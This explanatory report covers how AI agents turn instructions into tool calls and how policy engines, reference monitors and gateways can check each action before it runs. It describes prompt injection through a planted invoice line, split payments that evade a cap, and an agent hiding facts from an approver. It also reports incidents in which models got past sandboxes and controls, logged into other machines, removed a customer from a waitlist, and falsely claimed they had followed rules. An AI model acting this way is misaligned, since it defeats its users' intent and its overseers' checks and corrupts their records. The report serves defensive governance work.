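# Governing what AI agents decide and do: the step between written policy and security controls

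## What written policy covers, what security controls cover, and what neither covers

An AI agent is a language model that uses software tools in a loop, choosing its own next action to complete a task. If a user asks about an unpaid bill, a chatbot returns text for the user to act on, whereas an agent may look up the supplier, send a payment and write to confirm it before the user reviews any of these steps.

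Organisations have two established ways of governing AI agents. Written policy consists of laws, standards and company rules that state in ordinary language what an organisation wants. Security controls are technical limits on what a user account or program can reach, such as permissions, sandboxes and network rules. Neither establishes, when an agent proposes a particular action, whether that action is what the instruction and the policy called for.

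### Agents, tool calls and harnesses

A language model by itself only produces text. To act, it writes a tool call, which is text in an agreed format that names a tool and supplies arguments, for instance a payment tool with a payee, an account number and an amount. The harness, which is the ordinary software around the model, assembles the text the model reads, runs the model's tool calls, and adds the results to the text for the next round. This loop continues until the model produces a final answer instead of another call, or until the harness reaches a limit that its developers set.

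Nobody specifies the order of an agent's steps in advance. In *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026) call the sequence of steps in one run the agent's path, and they have seen paths range from a handful of steps to thousands. Two runs of the same agent on the same task can take different paths, because the model's output varies and the result of each step becomes part of the model's input for the next. The paper is conceptual and contains no experiments, but this variation follows from how agents work. A tester who approves an agent before release has therefore seen only some of its possible paths.

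The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), co-written with five other national cyber agencies, lists "accomplishing underspecified objectives" as one of the differences between agents and earlier language model systems. The following invented case shows why the word "underspecified" is important.

In this fictional example, a company uses an accounts-payable agent to handle bills from suppliers. The agent can search the finance mailbox, read supplier records, submit payments and send email. An employee types, "Pay the Hallam invoice." The invoice is for $5,000. Company rules require a manager's approval for payments above $1,000 and prohibit sharing supplier bank details outside the company. The instruction leaves several questions open. Hallam may have sent two invoices this month, someone may have already paid this one, or the account number on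 the invoice may differ from the one in the supplier record. An experienced clerk would settle these questions easily or ask the employee.

### Written policy

The European Union's AI Act, a 2024 regulation, is the most demanding general law on AI, and it reserves many of its heaviest duties for "high-risk" systems. *High-risk AI systems*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, describes two ways a system can fall into that class. The system may belong to a kind of product, such as a toy or a medical device, that already needs an outside safety assessment under the EU laws listed in the Act's Annex I. Or its intended use may fall within one of the eight areas in Annex III, which include biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and law enforcement.

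These duties do not apply yet, and many accounts of the Act still give the wrong start date. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the date for Annex III uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and the date for products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Lawmakers said they delayed the duties because the technical standards and the national arrangements for assessing systems were running late. The law firm Cooley (2025) listed the original dates when the delay was still a proposal, and Kaptein and colleagues give August 2026, which was correct when they wrote in March 2026. The amended text exempts most high-risk systems that are on the market before the new dates, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

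The high-risk rules probably don't cover the Hallam payment. On a plain reading, paying a supplier's bill belongs to none of the eight areas, whereas an agent that ranked job applicants would fall under employment. Even for high-risk systems, the duties don't directly govern individual actions. According to *Article 26*, a summary from the European Commission's service desk, an organisation that uses a high-risk system must follow the provider's instructions, arrange competent human oversight, monitor how the system runs and keep logs for at least six months. The oversight duty comes closest, since it puts a person in a position to step in, but the organisation largely has to work out which of an agent's several hundred daily actions that person should look at.

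Two voluntary frameworks are even further removed from individual decisions. The AI Risk Management Framework, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2023, arranges an institution's work under four headings: govern, map, measure and manage. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from the same year, specifies the policies, roles, risk assessments and internal audits that make up a management system for AI. A company can have an outside auditor certify that its system meets the standard. A company that followed either framework would have to decide who may approve payments by software and record that decision. An auditor could then confirm that the rule exists and that staff follow it. But neither framework includes a mechanism for approving or refusing a particular $5,000 transfer.

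NIST launched a programme on AI agents in February 2026. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* describes its support for industry-led standards, open protocols for connecting agents with other services, and research on agent security and identity. The programme opened with requests for comment, due by 9 March on agent security and by 2 April on identity and authorisation. NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) describes the planned guidelines as voluntary. The work on identity should help a bank establish which agent is calling and on whose behalf, but the launch documents do not address whether the user would have wanted the call.

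Joint guidance from six cyber agencies in Australia, the United States (two agencies), Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom comes much closer to governing individual actions. NCSC-NZ's *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* (2026) dates the guidance to 1 May. The agencies ask organisations to verify identity and authorisation while the agent runs, through a central policy decision point, or policy engine, which evaluates rules for each request and returns a verdict such as allow or deny. They want a person to approve any high-impact action, and system designers or operators, never the agent, to decide when approval is necessary. In uncertain situations, the agent should stop and refer the matter to a person. The agencies also suggest using a second agent to check new tasks against policy before execution.

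An organisation that adopts all of this has a place to put its rules, but it still has to write them. One item on the agencies' list for developers reads "Validate context to ensure the system correctly interprets intent before execution." Doing this is most of the difficulty, and the list gives no method for it. The agencies also advise using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. A company that took this literally would keep agents out of its supplier payments, which is a coherent position and avoids the Hallam problem if the company is willing to do without the agent.

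### Security controls

Security controls work at the opposite end, on the individual request, and each settles a fairly precise question.

| Control | Question it settles | In the Hallam case |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Who is making this request? | The payment system receives the request under the agent's own credentials, not a login that the finance team shares |
| Permissions | May this identity use this tool or record? | The agent may read supplier records and submit payments, and may not edit payroll |
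| Sandbox | What can a program touch on the machine where it runs? | A script that the agent writes to read a PDF invoice cannot open other files |
| Network rules | Which outside addresses can the program reach? | Traffic to the bank and the mail server goes through, and the rest does not |
| Logs | What happened, when, and under which identity? | An investigator can find the payment and the steps that led to it |

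Many of the failures in the agencies' guidance come from badly set controls. In one hypothetical scenario, an organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only at deployment. An attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow and can then do everything the agent can, including changing contracts and approving payments. No alert goes off, and the logs look legitimate because a trusted identity carried out each step. This pattern is called the confused deputy, in which a party with few rights gets a party with many rights to act for it.

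Better settings fix much of that. The agencies recommend giving each agent its own cryptographic identity and only the access its task requires, with credentials that expire when the task is done. They also recommend checking authorisation at every request, because permission granted at start-up may no longer be valid, and keeping agents in enclaves from which they cannot write to the logs.

Suppose the company has taken all of these measures. The accounts-payable agent still needs to read Hallam's bank details to pay Hallam, and to send email to answer suppliers' queries. An attacker adds a line to the PDF of the invoice, asking the payer to confirm the account details on file by writing to an address at the bottom of the page. This is a prompt injection, meaning text planted in material the agent reads so that the agent will treat it as an instruction. If the agent complies, it emails the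 bank details to the attacker using the read and send permissions it needs for its job. The message leaves through the mail server, which the network rules allow, and the log records the leak but doesn't prevent it.

Kaptein and colleagues write that "Access control prevents action categories; it cannot prevent action sequences." They concede that this is true of most implementations, but not every conceivable one. An external content filter would help in the Hallam case, since it could scan outgoing mail for account numbers and stop a plain copy. It would help less where the sensitive information has no recognisable format. Kaptein and colleagues give the example of an agent that sends an email after reading confidential deal data. The fault lies in the order of events, which no single string of characters would reveal.

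The company could also put its two rules into the agent's standing instructions, as most would. This is worth doing because an agent told not to send out bank details is less likely to send them. But the instruction is only more text that the model reads alongside the attacker's text. If the model still produces the tool call, the instruction doesn't stop the harness from running it.

### Five constructed tests

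In August 2026, Leslie Joseph, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, published *Does Your 'Agent Governance' End Up Governing Everything But The Agent Itself?*, which gives five short cases for companies to test their own arrangements against. In most of them, the agent takes only steps that its permissions and limits allow, and the organisation still ends up with something it did not want. The cases are hypothetical and show what controls could miss, but they include no figures on how often real agents behave this way or how often existing products catch it.

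The example closest to Hallam is a split payment. A policy caps each transaction at $1,000. An agent receives a request to pay $5,000 and sends five transfers of $1,000, each of which passes the check. The accounts-payable agent could do the same, because the company's rule applies only to payments above $1,000. The rule should refer to invoices instead, but the check would then need a running total for each invoice, which an ordinary permission system does not keep. Someone would also still have to decide what happens with a supplier whose contract provides for five monthly instalments.

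Reading records can add up in the same way. A support agent with permission to open individual customer records retrieves 200 of them in separate queries and compiles them into a segmented customer database. This is a bulk export that no individual user has the authority to make, but it would be hard to identify one lookup that broke the rule. In another of Joseph's cases, the total builds up across agents. Company policy allows one contact per customer per day, and five agents, each responsible for a different product line, each keep to that limit. The customer still hears from the company five times in one day, though someone who read any one agent's full log would find nothing wrong with it.

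The check fails in all of these cases because it has no memory of earlier actions. A policy engine with shared state (facts that persist across tasks and agents, such as running totals) could catch much of this once people had agreed on what to count. Joseph calls the cases unsolved, but that seems too strong for the split payment, because the same article describes vendors who block it by tying payments to an invoice number.

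The other two cases are harder to detect, because no total would reveal them. An agent has to refer a choice of vendor to a procurement manager. It presents the lowest unit cost, the fastest delivery and an existing relationship, but omits a pending lawsuit and a failed quality audit last quarter. The manager reasonably approves. On paper the control worked, because the right person gave approval at the right time. Joseph concludes that effective governance must verify the completeness of what the approver receives. That is difficult, because whoever verifies it has to know about the lawsuit from another source and judge which facts matter to the decision. The manager who approves the Hallam payment could be in the same position, with a summary that gives the amount and the due date but doesn't mention that the bank account on the invoice is new.

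In the last case, a user asks for the cheapest compliant cloud hosting provider. While researching, the agent finds that some migrations are much more complex than others and begins to give more weight to speed. It recommends a provider that costs 40% more but deploys faster. Whether this is a failure is debatable, because a good human consultant might make the same recommendation and the client might be grateful for it. But the consultant would be expected to say that the question had changed. The fault in Joseph's case is that the agent answered a different question from the one the user asked. An access check would not catch this, because the agent had permission to use every data source it consulted.

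All five cases assume that somebody can at least see what the agent is doing. Joseph notes that this may not be true when the agent comes from an outside vendor. The customer controls neither the code nor the prompts, may not see the agent's plan or individual steps, and has to rely on the vendor's claims about how it behaves.

A reported incident suggests that the pattern also occurs outside analysts' examples. On 11 August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) drew attention to an ABC News story from the day before, about an AI assistant that a user had asked to book gym classes. The assistant got the user the requested result by means the user had not explicitly approved. It made changes in the gym's booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the gym permits, and it removed another customer from a waiting list, which it could not undo. The directorate classes this as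 specification gaming, where an agent meets the literal objective but defeats its intention. This is a single secondhand account, and the notice gives no detail of the user's instructions or of what the booking system should have refused, so it is hard to tell how much of the trouble came from weak access control at the gym and how much from the agent's reading of the request.

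## How an agent turns an instruction into an action

The harness and the model repeat the same short cycle several times between an employee typing "Pay the Hallam invoice" and money leaving the company's account. During these cycles, the model settles the questions the instruction left open, usually with nobody watching.

### One round of the cycle

The harness first assembles the text the model will read: the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), a description of each tool, the user's request and the history of the task so far. In GitHub's *The agent loop*, which documents a command-line coding agent, the model receives the full conversation on every call, including all earlier tool calls and their results. The model keeps no memory of its own between calls, so anything the harness leaves out cannot affect the next action.

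Long tasks make this a practical problem. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn and exhaust the context window, the most text a model can handle in one call. The harness then has to drop or summarise part of the history, which may include a company rule or a detail from an invoice.

Next, the model interprets the request, chooses a tool and fills in the arguments, all within the same process of generating text. Many models write out some reasoning first. A finished payment call specifies one account number and one amount, whether or not the model evaluated any alternatives.

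A tool call has no effect until the harness runs it. In Strands Agents, an open-source toolkit for building agents, the harness validates the request, looks up the tool in a registry and executes it. This kind of validation mostly checks form, so a payment to the wrong supplier will pass if the amount is a number and the account number has the right number of digits.

The harness then returns the result and starts the next round. According to Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, its toolkit does this without handing control back to the developer's code. A developer who wants to review an action before it runs has to add that review to the loop.

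| Step | Decision | Made by | Record that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assemble the input | Which instructions, history and documents the model reads | Harness | The full input, if the harness saves it |
| Interpret the request | Which invoice, which account, what "pay" covers | Model | Any reasoning the model writes down, which may be incomplete or wrong |
| Choose a tool and arguments | Whether to read, pay, email or stop, and with what details | Model | The exact tool call |
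| Run the call | Whether the request is well formed and the tool exists | Harness | A log entry, plus the payment system's own records |
| Return the result | What the model can take into account in the next round | Tool and harness | The text of the result |

Kaptein and colleagues represent each step on an agent's path as a type, an input and an output. A log in that form would let an investigator reconstruct what happened, but it would contain the least detail about how the agent interpreted information. If the agent paid one account when an earlier result contained another, the investigator could see both facts but would have to guess why the agent chose the account it paid.

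### The choices in the Hallam payment

Suppose the agent first searches the finance mailbox for "Hallam invoice". The search returns two messages, sent nine days apart, each with a PDF for $5,000. These could be two bills, or one bill and a reminder. The agent could tell which by comparing the invoice numbers, but it would have to open both files. If it opens only the newer one, it may never notice the ambiguity.

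The account number in the newer PDF also differs from the one in the supplier record. Hallam may have changed banks, or someone may be attempting invoice fraud. A careful clerk would phone Hallam on a number already on file. The agent can stop and ask the employee. If it makes the payment instead, it has to enter one of the two account numbers, and the harness will accept either.

Suppose the agent submits a $5,000 payment and the payment system rejects it, with a message that payments above $1,000 need a manager's approval. That message becomes part of the model's input for the next round. The model may then ask the manager, or it may send five payments of $1,000, as in Joseph's split-payment case. The employee's four-word instruction doesn't rule out splitting the payment. Splitting it would defeat the purpose of the approval rule, but the model has to infer that purpose from a short error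 message.

### Four causes of dangerous actions

An agent can get these choices wrong for different reasons. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which describes a classifier that screens the actions of the company's coding agent, lists four causes and gives examples from an internal incident log.

An overeager agent understands the user's goal and tries to help, but takes more initiative than the user would approve. In one logged case, an agent got an authentication error partway through a task and began searching configuration files for other access tokens without asking. In other incidents, one agent uploaded an engineer's GitHub token to an internal computing cluster, and another tried to run migrations (changes to a database's structure or contents) on a live production database. Anthropic considers this behaviour tricky to catch because it looks like reasonable problem-solving.

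In an honest mistake, the agent misjudges how much an action will affect, for example because it assumes a shared resource is a test copy. The "cancel my job" case seems to be an example. A user typed those words, and the agent queried the cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, though it could have been a colleague's.

The "clean up old branches" case is harder to classify. Programmers keep separate lines of work in branches, some on their own machines and some on a shared server. The agent listed the branches on the server, selected a group by name and issued a command to delete them, though the user may have meant only the local ones. Anthropic attributes the deletion to overeagerness, yet it also says that the agent misinterpreted the instruction, which sounds more like an honest mistake. The difference affects the remedy, because looking up who owns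 a branch or a job would expose a mistake about ownership but would do little to stop an agent that knowingly uses a token issued for another task.

The third cause is prompt injection, such as the line planted in Hallam's PDF. Some defences lock the agent's plan before it reads untrusted text like this.

The last cause is a misaligned model, by which Anthropic means one that pursues a goal of its own. At the time of Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, Anthropic wrote that it did not see this in practice, although it evaluated every model for it before release. That statement is not evidence about the models Anthropic has released since.

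The tool call alone often doesn't show the cause. An agent might pay Hallam a second $5,000 because it decided to clear an old balance nobody had mentioned, or because it mistook a reminder for a new bill. If the money goes to the new account number, an attacker may have planted that number. Anthropic blocks the action in all four cases, which is sensible for a check that has to decide on the spot. Whoever has to prevent a repeat still needs to find the cause.

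### Two incidents at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes staff use of an internal model designed to work on its own for very long periods. In one evaluation, the model worked on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and found a significant improvement. It had been told to post its results only to Slack, the company's messaging service, but the contest's instructions ask entrants to submit results as a pull request, a proposed change to a public GitHub repository. The model followed the contest's instructions. It spent an hour getting past a sandbox meant to block outside access, where earlier models had given up, and then opened the pull request.

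OpenAI closed the pull request quickly, but other participants had already seen it and used the method. Six later record submissions cite it. When an action discloses information, being able to reverse it in the software may help very little.

In a second case, OpenAI asked the model to solve a problem. The model found that other systems had submitted successful but private solutions and tried to recover them from the evaluation's servers. When a control blocked its first attempt, it continued by other means and wrote in its comments to the user that it was getting around the control. OpenAI observes that each step in such a sequence can look acceptable even when nobody would approve the outcome.

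OpenAI paused access to the model, built new tests from the failures and added a monitor that reviews the whole session. It then replayed a small set of the earlier situations. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low severity. In one miss, the model found that a computing resource had disappeared and began logging into the same user's other running machines. It also tried to log into other employees' machines, but failed. In another, it responded to stuck processes by running a command that would have killed every process it had permission to kill on that machine, but the command timed out.

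This is OpenAI's account of its own product, and it gives no figures for how often such actions occurred. But the company had little reason to invent embarrassing details, and the pull request was public. OpenAI calls the actions misaligned. By Anthropic's definitions, the pull request looks more like overeagerness, because the model was still working on the task it had been given. It also resembles prompt injection in one respect, since text in a document overrode the user's instruction, although the contest's organisers meant no harm.

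### Why a rule in the prompt only changes the odds

The instruction to post only to Slack failed to prevent the pull request because instructions only change how likely a language model is to produce a given output. A model writes in small pieces called tokens. At each step, it calculates a probability for every possible next token, given all the text so far, and the software picks one, usually with some randomness. A rule in the system prompt is part of that text. It can make a forbidden tool call much less likely, but the probability rarely falls to zero. The probability also depends on the rest of the input, so a persuasive sentence in an invoice can raise it again.

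Turning off the randomness wouldn't solve this. The model would then tend to give the same output for the same input, but each task brings new input, and for some inputs the forbidden call will be the most probable continuation. A coded rule in the harness, such as one that refuses any payment above $1,000 without an approval on record, blocks the call however probable it was. Kaptein and colleagues therefore don't count prompting as a form of enforcement.

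### How often agents follow written rules

Researchers can measure how far a prompt shifts the odds. *HANDBOOK.md* (Panavas, Minus and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents follow a long company handbook while doing ordinary office work. The authors work at Surge AI, which makes data and training environments for AI developers. They wrote 65 tasks set in ten fictional companies, covering finance, human resources, insurance, logistics and medical billing. Each task has its own handbook of 20 to 124 pages, with rules and thresholds changed so that a model cannot rely on having seen another version. A typical request is to handle the day's unread email according to the handbook. Runs average about 30 tool calls.

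The researchers ran each task four times with each of 30 model configurations, or 260 runs per configuration. Ordinary code then checked the final state of the files, mailboxes and other services against 824 criteria. About 28% of the criteria cover things the agent must not do, such as filing an unauthorised termination. A run passes only if it meets every criterion for its task.

In the July 2026 results, the best configuration, Claude Fable 5 at its highest reasoning setting, passed 36.2% of runs. Three newer models, Gemini 4 Neon, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, share first place on Surge AI's *DAYJOB* leaderboard page at 52.3%.

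A run can fail because the agent left out a required spreadsheet column, so these scores don't mean that the best agents break a rule in almost half of their runs. When Panavas and colleagues allowed one missed criterion, the score for Claude Opus 4.8 at its highest setting rose from 21.9% to roughly 46%. But they point out that the missed criterion is frequently a control such as an approval or a hold. The agents also had no user to consult and were told not to ask for clarification, so the test probably understates how well an agent would do if it could ask questions of the employee who assigned the task.

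One of the failures resembles the Hallam case. A handbook required a manager's approval, posted in a particular Slack channel, for certain items above $5,000. For one $7,500 charge, the only approval came from the junior analyst who had incurred the expense. Claude Opus 4.8 flagged the charge, found the approval and looked up five user profiles to check who had posted it. In its written reasoning, it then confused the analyst with the finance controller, and it cleared the charge. Afterwards it messaged the real controller to confirm that every item above $5,000 had documented approval.

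Nearly every failed run ended with the agent confidently reporting that it had followed the handbook. In a pharmacy task, Gemini 3.5 Flash submitted a request to an insurer with a lab result that was one day too old. The model had never opened the file, yet it reported following the procedure strictly. A company that relies on the agent's closing summary as its record would miss many of these failures. Panavas and colleagues conclude that models treat the handbook as one more source whose influence fades over a long task, and they recommend enforcing hard limits outside the model.

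HANDBOOK.md averages its repeated runs, so its headline score doesn't show whether an agent succeeds consistently on the same task. The tau-bench family of tests, in which an agent serves a simulated customer under a company's written policy, does measure this. *𝜏-knowledge*, from Sierra, a company that builds customer-service agents, added a banking version in March 2026. The agent has to find the relevant rules among 698 documents, and an average task draws on 18.6 of them and takes 9.5 tool calls. Sierra reports Pass^1, the share of tasks an agent completes in a single attempt, and Pass^4, the share it completes in all four of four attempts.

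The best model at launch, GPT-5.2, passed 25.5% of tasks on one attempt and 9.3% on all four attempts. GPT-5.5 later reached 37.4% and 20.6%. Artificial Analysis, which tests models independently, has since recorded 51.3% for Qwen3.8 Max in its own runs of the banking tasks. Finding the right document is only part of the difficulty. At launch, even agents that were given the relevant documents passed only about 40% of tasks. On the older airline, retail and telecom versions, where the policies run to a few pages, leading models routinely pass more than 80% on a single attempt. Sierra also found that many models took the expected actions and then added others without permission, such as filing a fraud dispute alongside a card replacement.

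Both tests score whole tasks, so their scores don't separate rule-breaking from ordinary failure. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) relabelled runs from a newer version of tau-bench to count violations separately. It found at least one policy violation in 123 of 164 runs by GLM-4.7-Flash and in 151 of 163 by Qwen3-30B-A3B. In a different test, made up of office tasks, GLM-5.2 violated policy in 8 of 60 runs. The first two are small models, well short of the current best, and the policies include minor matters such as guidelines on how to communicate with customers. The labels matched human judgement on 27 of 30 sampled runs in the customer-service test and 24 of 30 in the office tasks.

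### What 98% per step means over 50 steps

Small failure rates add up over a long task. Suppose an agent complies with company rules 98% of the time at each step and takes 50 steps. If a violation at one step doesn't affect the chance of a violation at another, the chance of a run with no violations is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. To have a 95% chance of a clean run, the agent would need to comply about 99.9% of the time at each step. Results on another set of office tasks are consistent with this. Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that models pass most individual checks but complete only around half of the tasks, because one failed check fails the whole task.

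The 36% is only a rough guide because it assumes that steps are independent, and in a real run they are not. When steps depend on each other, 98% compliance at each step could leave anywhere from 0% to 98% of runs free of violations. The average is one violation per run in every case (50 × 0.02), but the violations may be spread evenly across runs or concentrated in a few very bad ones.

Violations are likely to cluster somewhat, because the result of one step becomes input for later ones and a single error can cause several violations. Claude Opus 4.8 confused two people once, and that mistake led to both the cleared expense and the false assurance to the controller. When violations cluster this way, more than 36% of runs are clean, but the bad runs are worse.

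Failures also cluster by task. If every banking task were equally hard for GPT-5.5 and its attempts were independent, a 37.4% success rate would give four successes in a row about 2% of the time (0.374⁴). Sierra measured 20.6%, so the model must pass some tasks quite reliably and fail others nearly every time. In one HANDBOOK.md task, a vice-president without the necessary authority ordered an employee's dismissal, and GPT-5.5 carried it out in all three runs that Surge AI examined. A company that tested the agent only on other tasks could easily conclude that it was safe.

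The compliance rate may also fall as a run goes on. OpenAI found that its models retained instructions less well over long runs, though training them to retain instructions helped. If compliance were 98% for the first 25 steps and 96% for the next 25, and the steps were still treated as independent, the chance of a clean run would drop to about 22%.

But many steps give an agent no opportunity to break a particular rule. In the Hallam case, the agent can't break the approval rule by searching the mailbox or reading a supplier record. The rule applies when the agent submits a payment, and at 98% compliance, an agent that submits two payments has a 96% chance of following the rule both times. That figure assumes ordinary invoices, but an attacker can keep rewording the planted line in the PDF until it works, then send it to every company that uses the same agent.

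## Stopping an action for a check before it runs

An instruction can only make a bad payment less likely. To stop one, software has to hold the payment until something other than the agent has judged it. A checkpoint is a place where software does this. The accounts-payable agent can still write a call that pays the wrong account, but no money moves until the checkpoint releases the call.

### The reference monitor

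Checkpoints are much older than language models. In the early 1970s, the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. In *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, Anderson (1972) reported for an expert panel that existing machines could not withstand a malicious user who had a legitimate account and could write programs. The panel recommended building systems around a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what the program's user may do.

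An agent is in much the same position as that user. It has legitimate access to the finance mailbox and the payment system, and a prompt injection may change how it uses them.

Anderson set three requirements for the mechanism that makes the comparison. It must be tamper-proof, since a user who can alter it can authorise anything. The system must invoke it every time, and any program exempt from the check becomes part of the security mechanism and has to meet the same requirements. It must be small enough to analyse and test completely, because otherwise nobody can know that it works in every case.

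GCOS III, a commercial operating system of the time, failed these requirements. The hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory, but lifted that limit while the operating system was working on the program's behalf. Treating the whole operating system as the monitor would not have helped, because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were far too many to test fully.

A rule in an agent's system prompt can't reliably stop an action, because text an attacker plants in the agent's input can override it. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) concludes that the check must run outside the model and cover every way the agent can act.

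It is hard to demonstrate that checks cover every path an agent can take. *Governed MCP* (2026) describes an experimental operating system that checks agents' calls made through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. The author first claimed that all 123 paths from agent to system went through a check, but withdrew the claim after a rebuilt test counted 59 paths and found that 43 of them did. The author still reports complete coverage for tool calls, and discloses six unchecked paths at a lower level of the system.

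A mechanism can meet all three of Anderson's requirements and still enforce a poor rule, such as the per-transaction cap in Joseph's split-payment case.

### Enforcing a verdict and deciding it

Engineers usually build a checkpoint in two parts. The enforcement point pauses the action and carries out the decision, while the decision point, or policy engine, evaluates the rules. In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026), the enforcement point is a monitor that sends a description of the proposed action, including its type, arguments and context, to a separate policy engine. If the engine returns "allow", the monitor releases the action. If it returns "deny", the monitor blocks the action and returns an explanation. For web requests, the monitor can also change the action, for instance by adding a password or key on the server side so the agent doesn't have to hold it.

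This division lets a company keep enforcement points in many agents and still change its approval threshold in one place. But every enforcement point depends on the engine being reachable, and the engine can evaluate only what the description contains, so a rule about account numbers cannot work if the description leaves out the account number.

### One payment through a checkpoint

Suppose the agent has found the two Hallam emails and writes a call to pay $5,000 to the account in the newer PDF. The enforcement point captures the call before the harness runs it, and the harness waits.

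Next, the checkpoint normalises the call by putting it into a standard form. One payment tool may take dollars and another cents, and a rule about $1,000 has to work for both. Tool names matter too. Microsoft's *Agent Governance Toolkit Threat Model* warns that a tool registered under an unexpected name bypasses rules that use its usual name.

The call contains a payee, an account and an amount, but the company's rule also depends on whether a manager has approved the payment. The checkpoint therefore adds the missing context, ideally directly from the approval system and the supplier record. It shouldn't rely on the agent for this information, because it would then repeat mistakes such as Claude Opus 4.8's mix-up over the approver in the HANDBOOK.md test.

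The policy engine then evaluates the rules and returns a decision. Here it could deny the payment because there is no approval on record, or send it to a manager with a note that the account number is new. After a denial, the agent may try five smaller payments instead, so the checkpoint needs to check the next call against the earlier ones.

*Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) describes this cycle formally. The monitor stores a set of facts, s. When the agent proposes a tool call, t, the monitor suspends it and computes what the facts would become if the call ran, s′ = Δ(s, t). If the policy blocks s′, the monitor discards it, keeps s and sends the agent the reason. Otherwise the call runs and s′ replaces s.

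In the Hallam case, s could be the amount paid on the invoice without approval. After one transfer of $1,000, s is $1,000. A second would make s′ $2,000, which is over the limit, so the monitor blocks it and s stays at $1,000. If the monitor had added the money before deciding and never subtracted it, the company's total would include payments the monitor had blocked.

After an "allow" verdict, the tool runs and the checkpoint records the call, the verdict and the facts it was based on. The record should also include what happened next, since the bank may still reject a payment that the checkpoint allowed.

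The checkpoint can delay its decision until more of the task is visible. *Kairos* (2026) describes a monitor that can hold an action's effects and validate them later. It can stage changes to files and discard them if they fail the check. A message or payment to an outside party can't be undone once sent, so the monitor can only delay it, and if the agent needs the reply, the agent has to wait too. A Hallam payment, for example, could stay in a queue until the agent had opened both PDFs. If the monitor then blocks the payment, it must notify the agent, or the agent may email Hallam to confirm a payment that never went out.

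### Where to put the checkpoint

The same payment passes through several pieces of software on its way to the bank, and a company could check it at any of them.

| Place | What a check there can see | What it misses | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own code | Whatever the developer passes to it, including the task and the model's written reasoning | Actions taken through other code | The agent's developer |
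| Framework middleware (code that the harness runs around each tool call) | The tool, its arguments and often the conversation | Tools outside the framework, and what a tool does once it starts | The team that builds the harness |
| Model endpoint | The full text sent to the model and the tool call in its reply | Whether the call ran, and what a script does without consulting the model | The company or the model provider |
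| Tool or API gateway | Requests and responses for every agent that uses the gateway | Requests that reach a tool by another route, and often the user's instruction | A central platform or security team |
| Operating system | Files, processes and network connections, including those a script opens | The business meaning of an action, and usually the content of encrypted traffic | Whoever administers the machine |
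| Destination system | The final request and the current records | Why the agent made the request, and what it did elsewhere | The owner of that system, such as the finance department or the bank |

A check close to the model has the most information about what the user wanted, but it may have little about what happens when the action runs. Suppose the agent runs a script to sort a folder of invoices, and the script also copies a file to an outside server. Middleware receives only the request to run the script. *Kairos* makes the general point that monitors at this level can detect only the actions an agent declares.

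*AgentBouncer* (2026) instead intercepts system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system to open a file or start a process, and evaluates each one before it takes effect. A separate proxy handles network requests. AgentBouncer could stop the copying and let the sorting continue. It would be poorly suited to enforcing the approval rule, however, because a connection to the bank looks much the same whether or not a manager has approved the payment.

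A gateway is a reasonable compromise for a company with many agents. *Causality Laundering* (2026) describes one that runs in a separate process from the model and is the only route to the tools. The agent can't edit the gateway's rules, and engineers can test each layer of the check on its own. But an agent can bypass the gateway if the company's deployment leaves another route to the tools open.

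When the destination system does the check, the route the request took matters much less. In the design of *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026), cloud systems reject any change that doesn't carry the broker's credentials, so an agent can't make changes by avoiding the broker. The Hallam payment system already does something similar when it rejects a $5,000 payment without a manager's approval. This is probably the best place for a hard limit on money, provided the company controls the system or can persuade its owner to add the rule. It is a poor place to catch a misunderstanding about which invoice the employee meant.

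### Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit

In April 2026, Microsoft released the Agent Governance Toolkit, a free, open-source set of packages for checking agents' actions. The consultancy Rubinlake's review, *Agent Governance Toolkit*, covers releases up to version 4.1.0 and still describes the toolkit as a public preview whose interfaces may change.

According to Microsoft's *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit*, the toolkit uses agent frameworks' existing extension points to intercept tool calls, access to resources and messages between agents, so developers don't have to rewrite their agents. Microsoft says it can also work at the MCP boundary, where it scans tool descriptions for hidden instructions and inspects what the tools return.

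The simplest way to add such a check takes two lines of code. In the example on the home page of Microsoft's *Agent Governance Toolkit*, a developer passes a tool to a function called `govern()`, which returns a version that checks a policy file on every call. The sample policy denies actions such as "drop" and "delete", requires approval for sending email, and allows everything else. It would hold the email that leaks Hallam's bank details until the security team approved it, but it would allow the $5,000 payment because neither the denial rule nor the approval rule covers payments.

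Wrapping a tool also leaves the original in the program, and code that calls the original skips the check. *Stop Means Stop* (2026), which describes a different gate for agent frameworks, includes a scanner that searches source code for such calls. The scanner can't detect calls that the software assembles while running or calls within external libraries, and the paper claims only that it makes accidental bypass harder.

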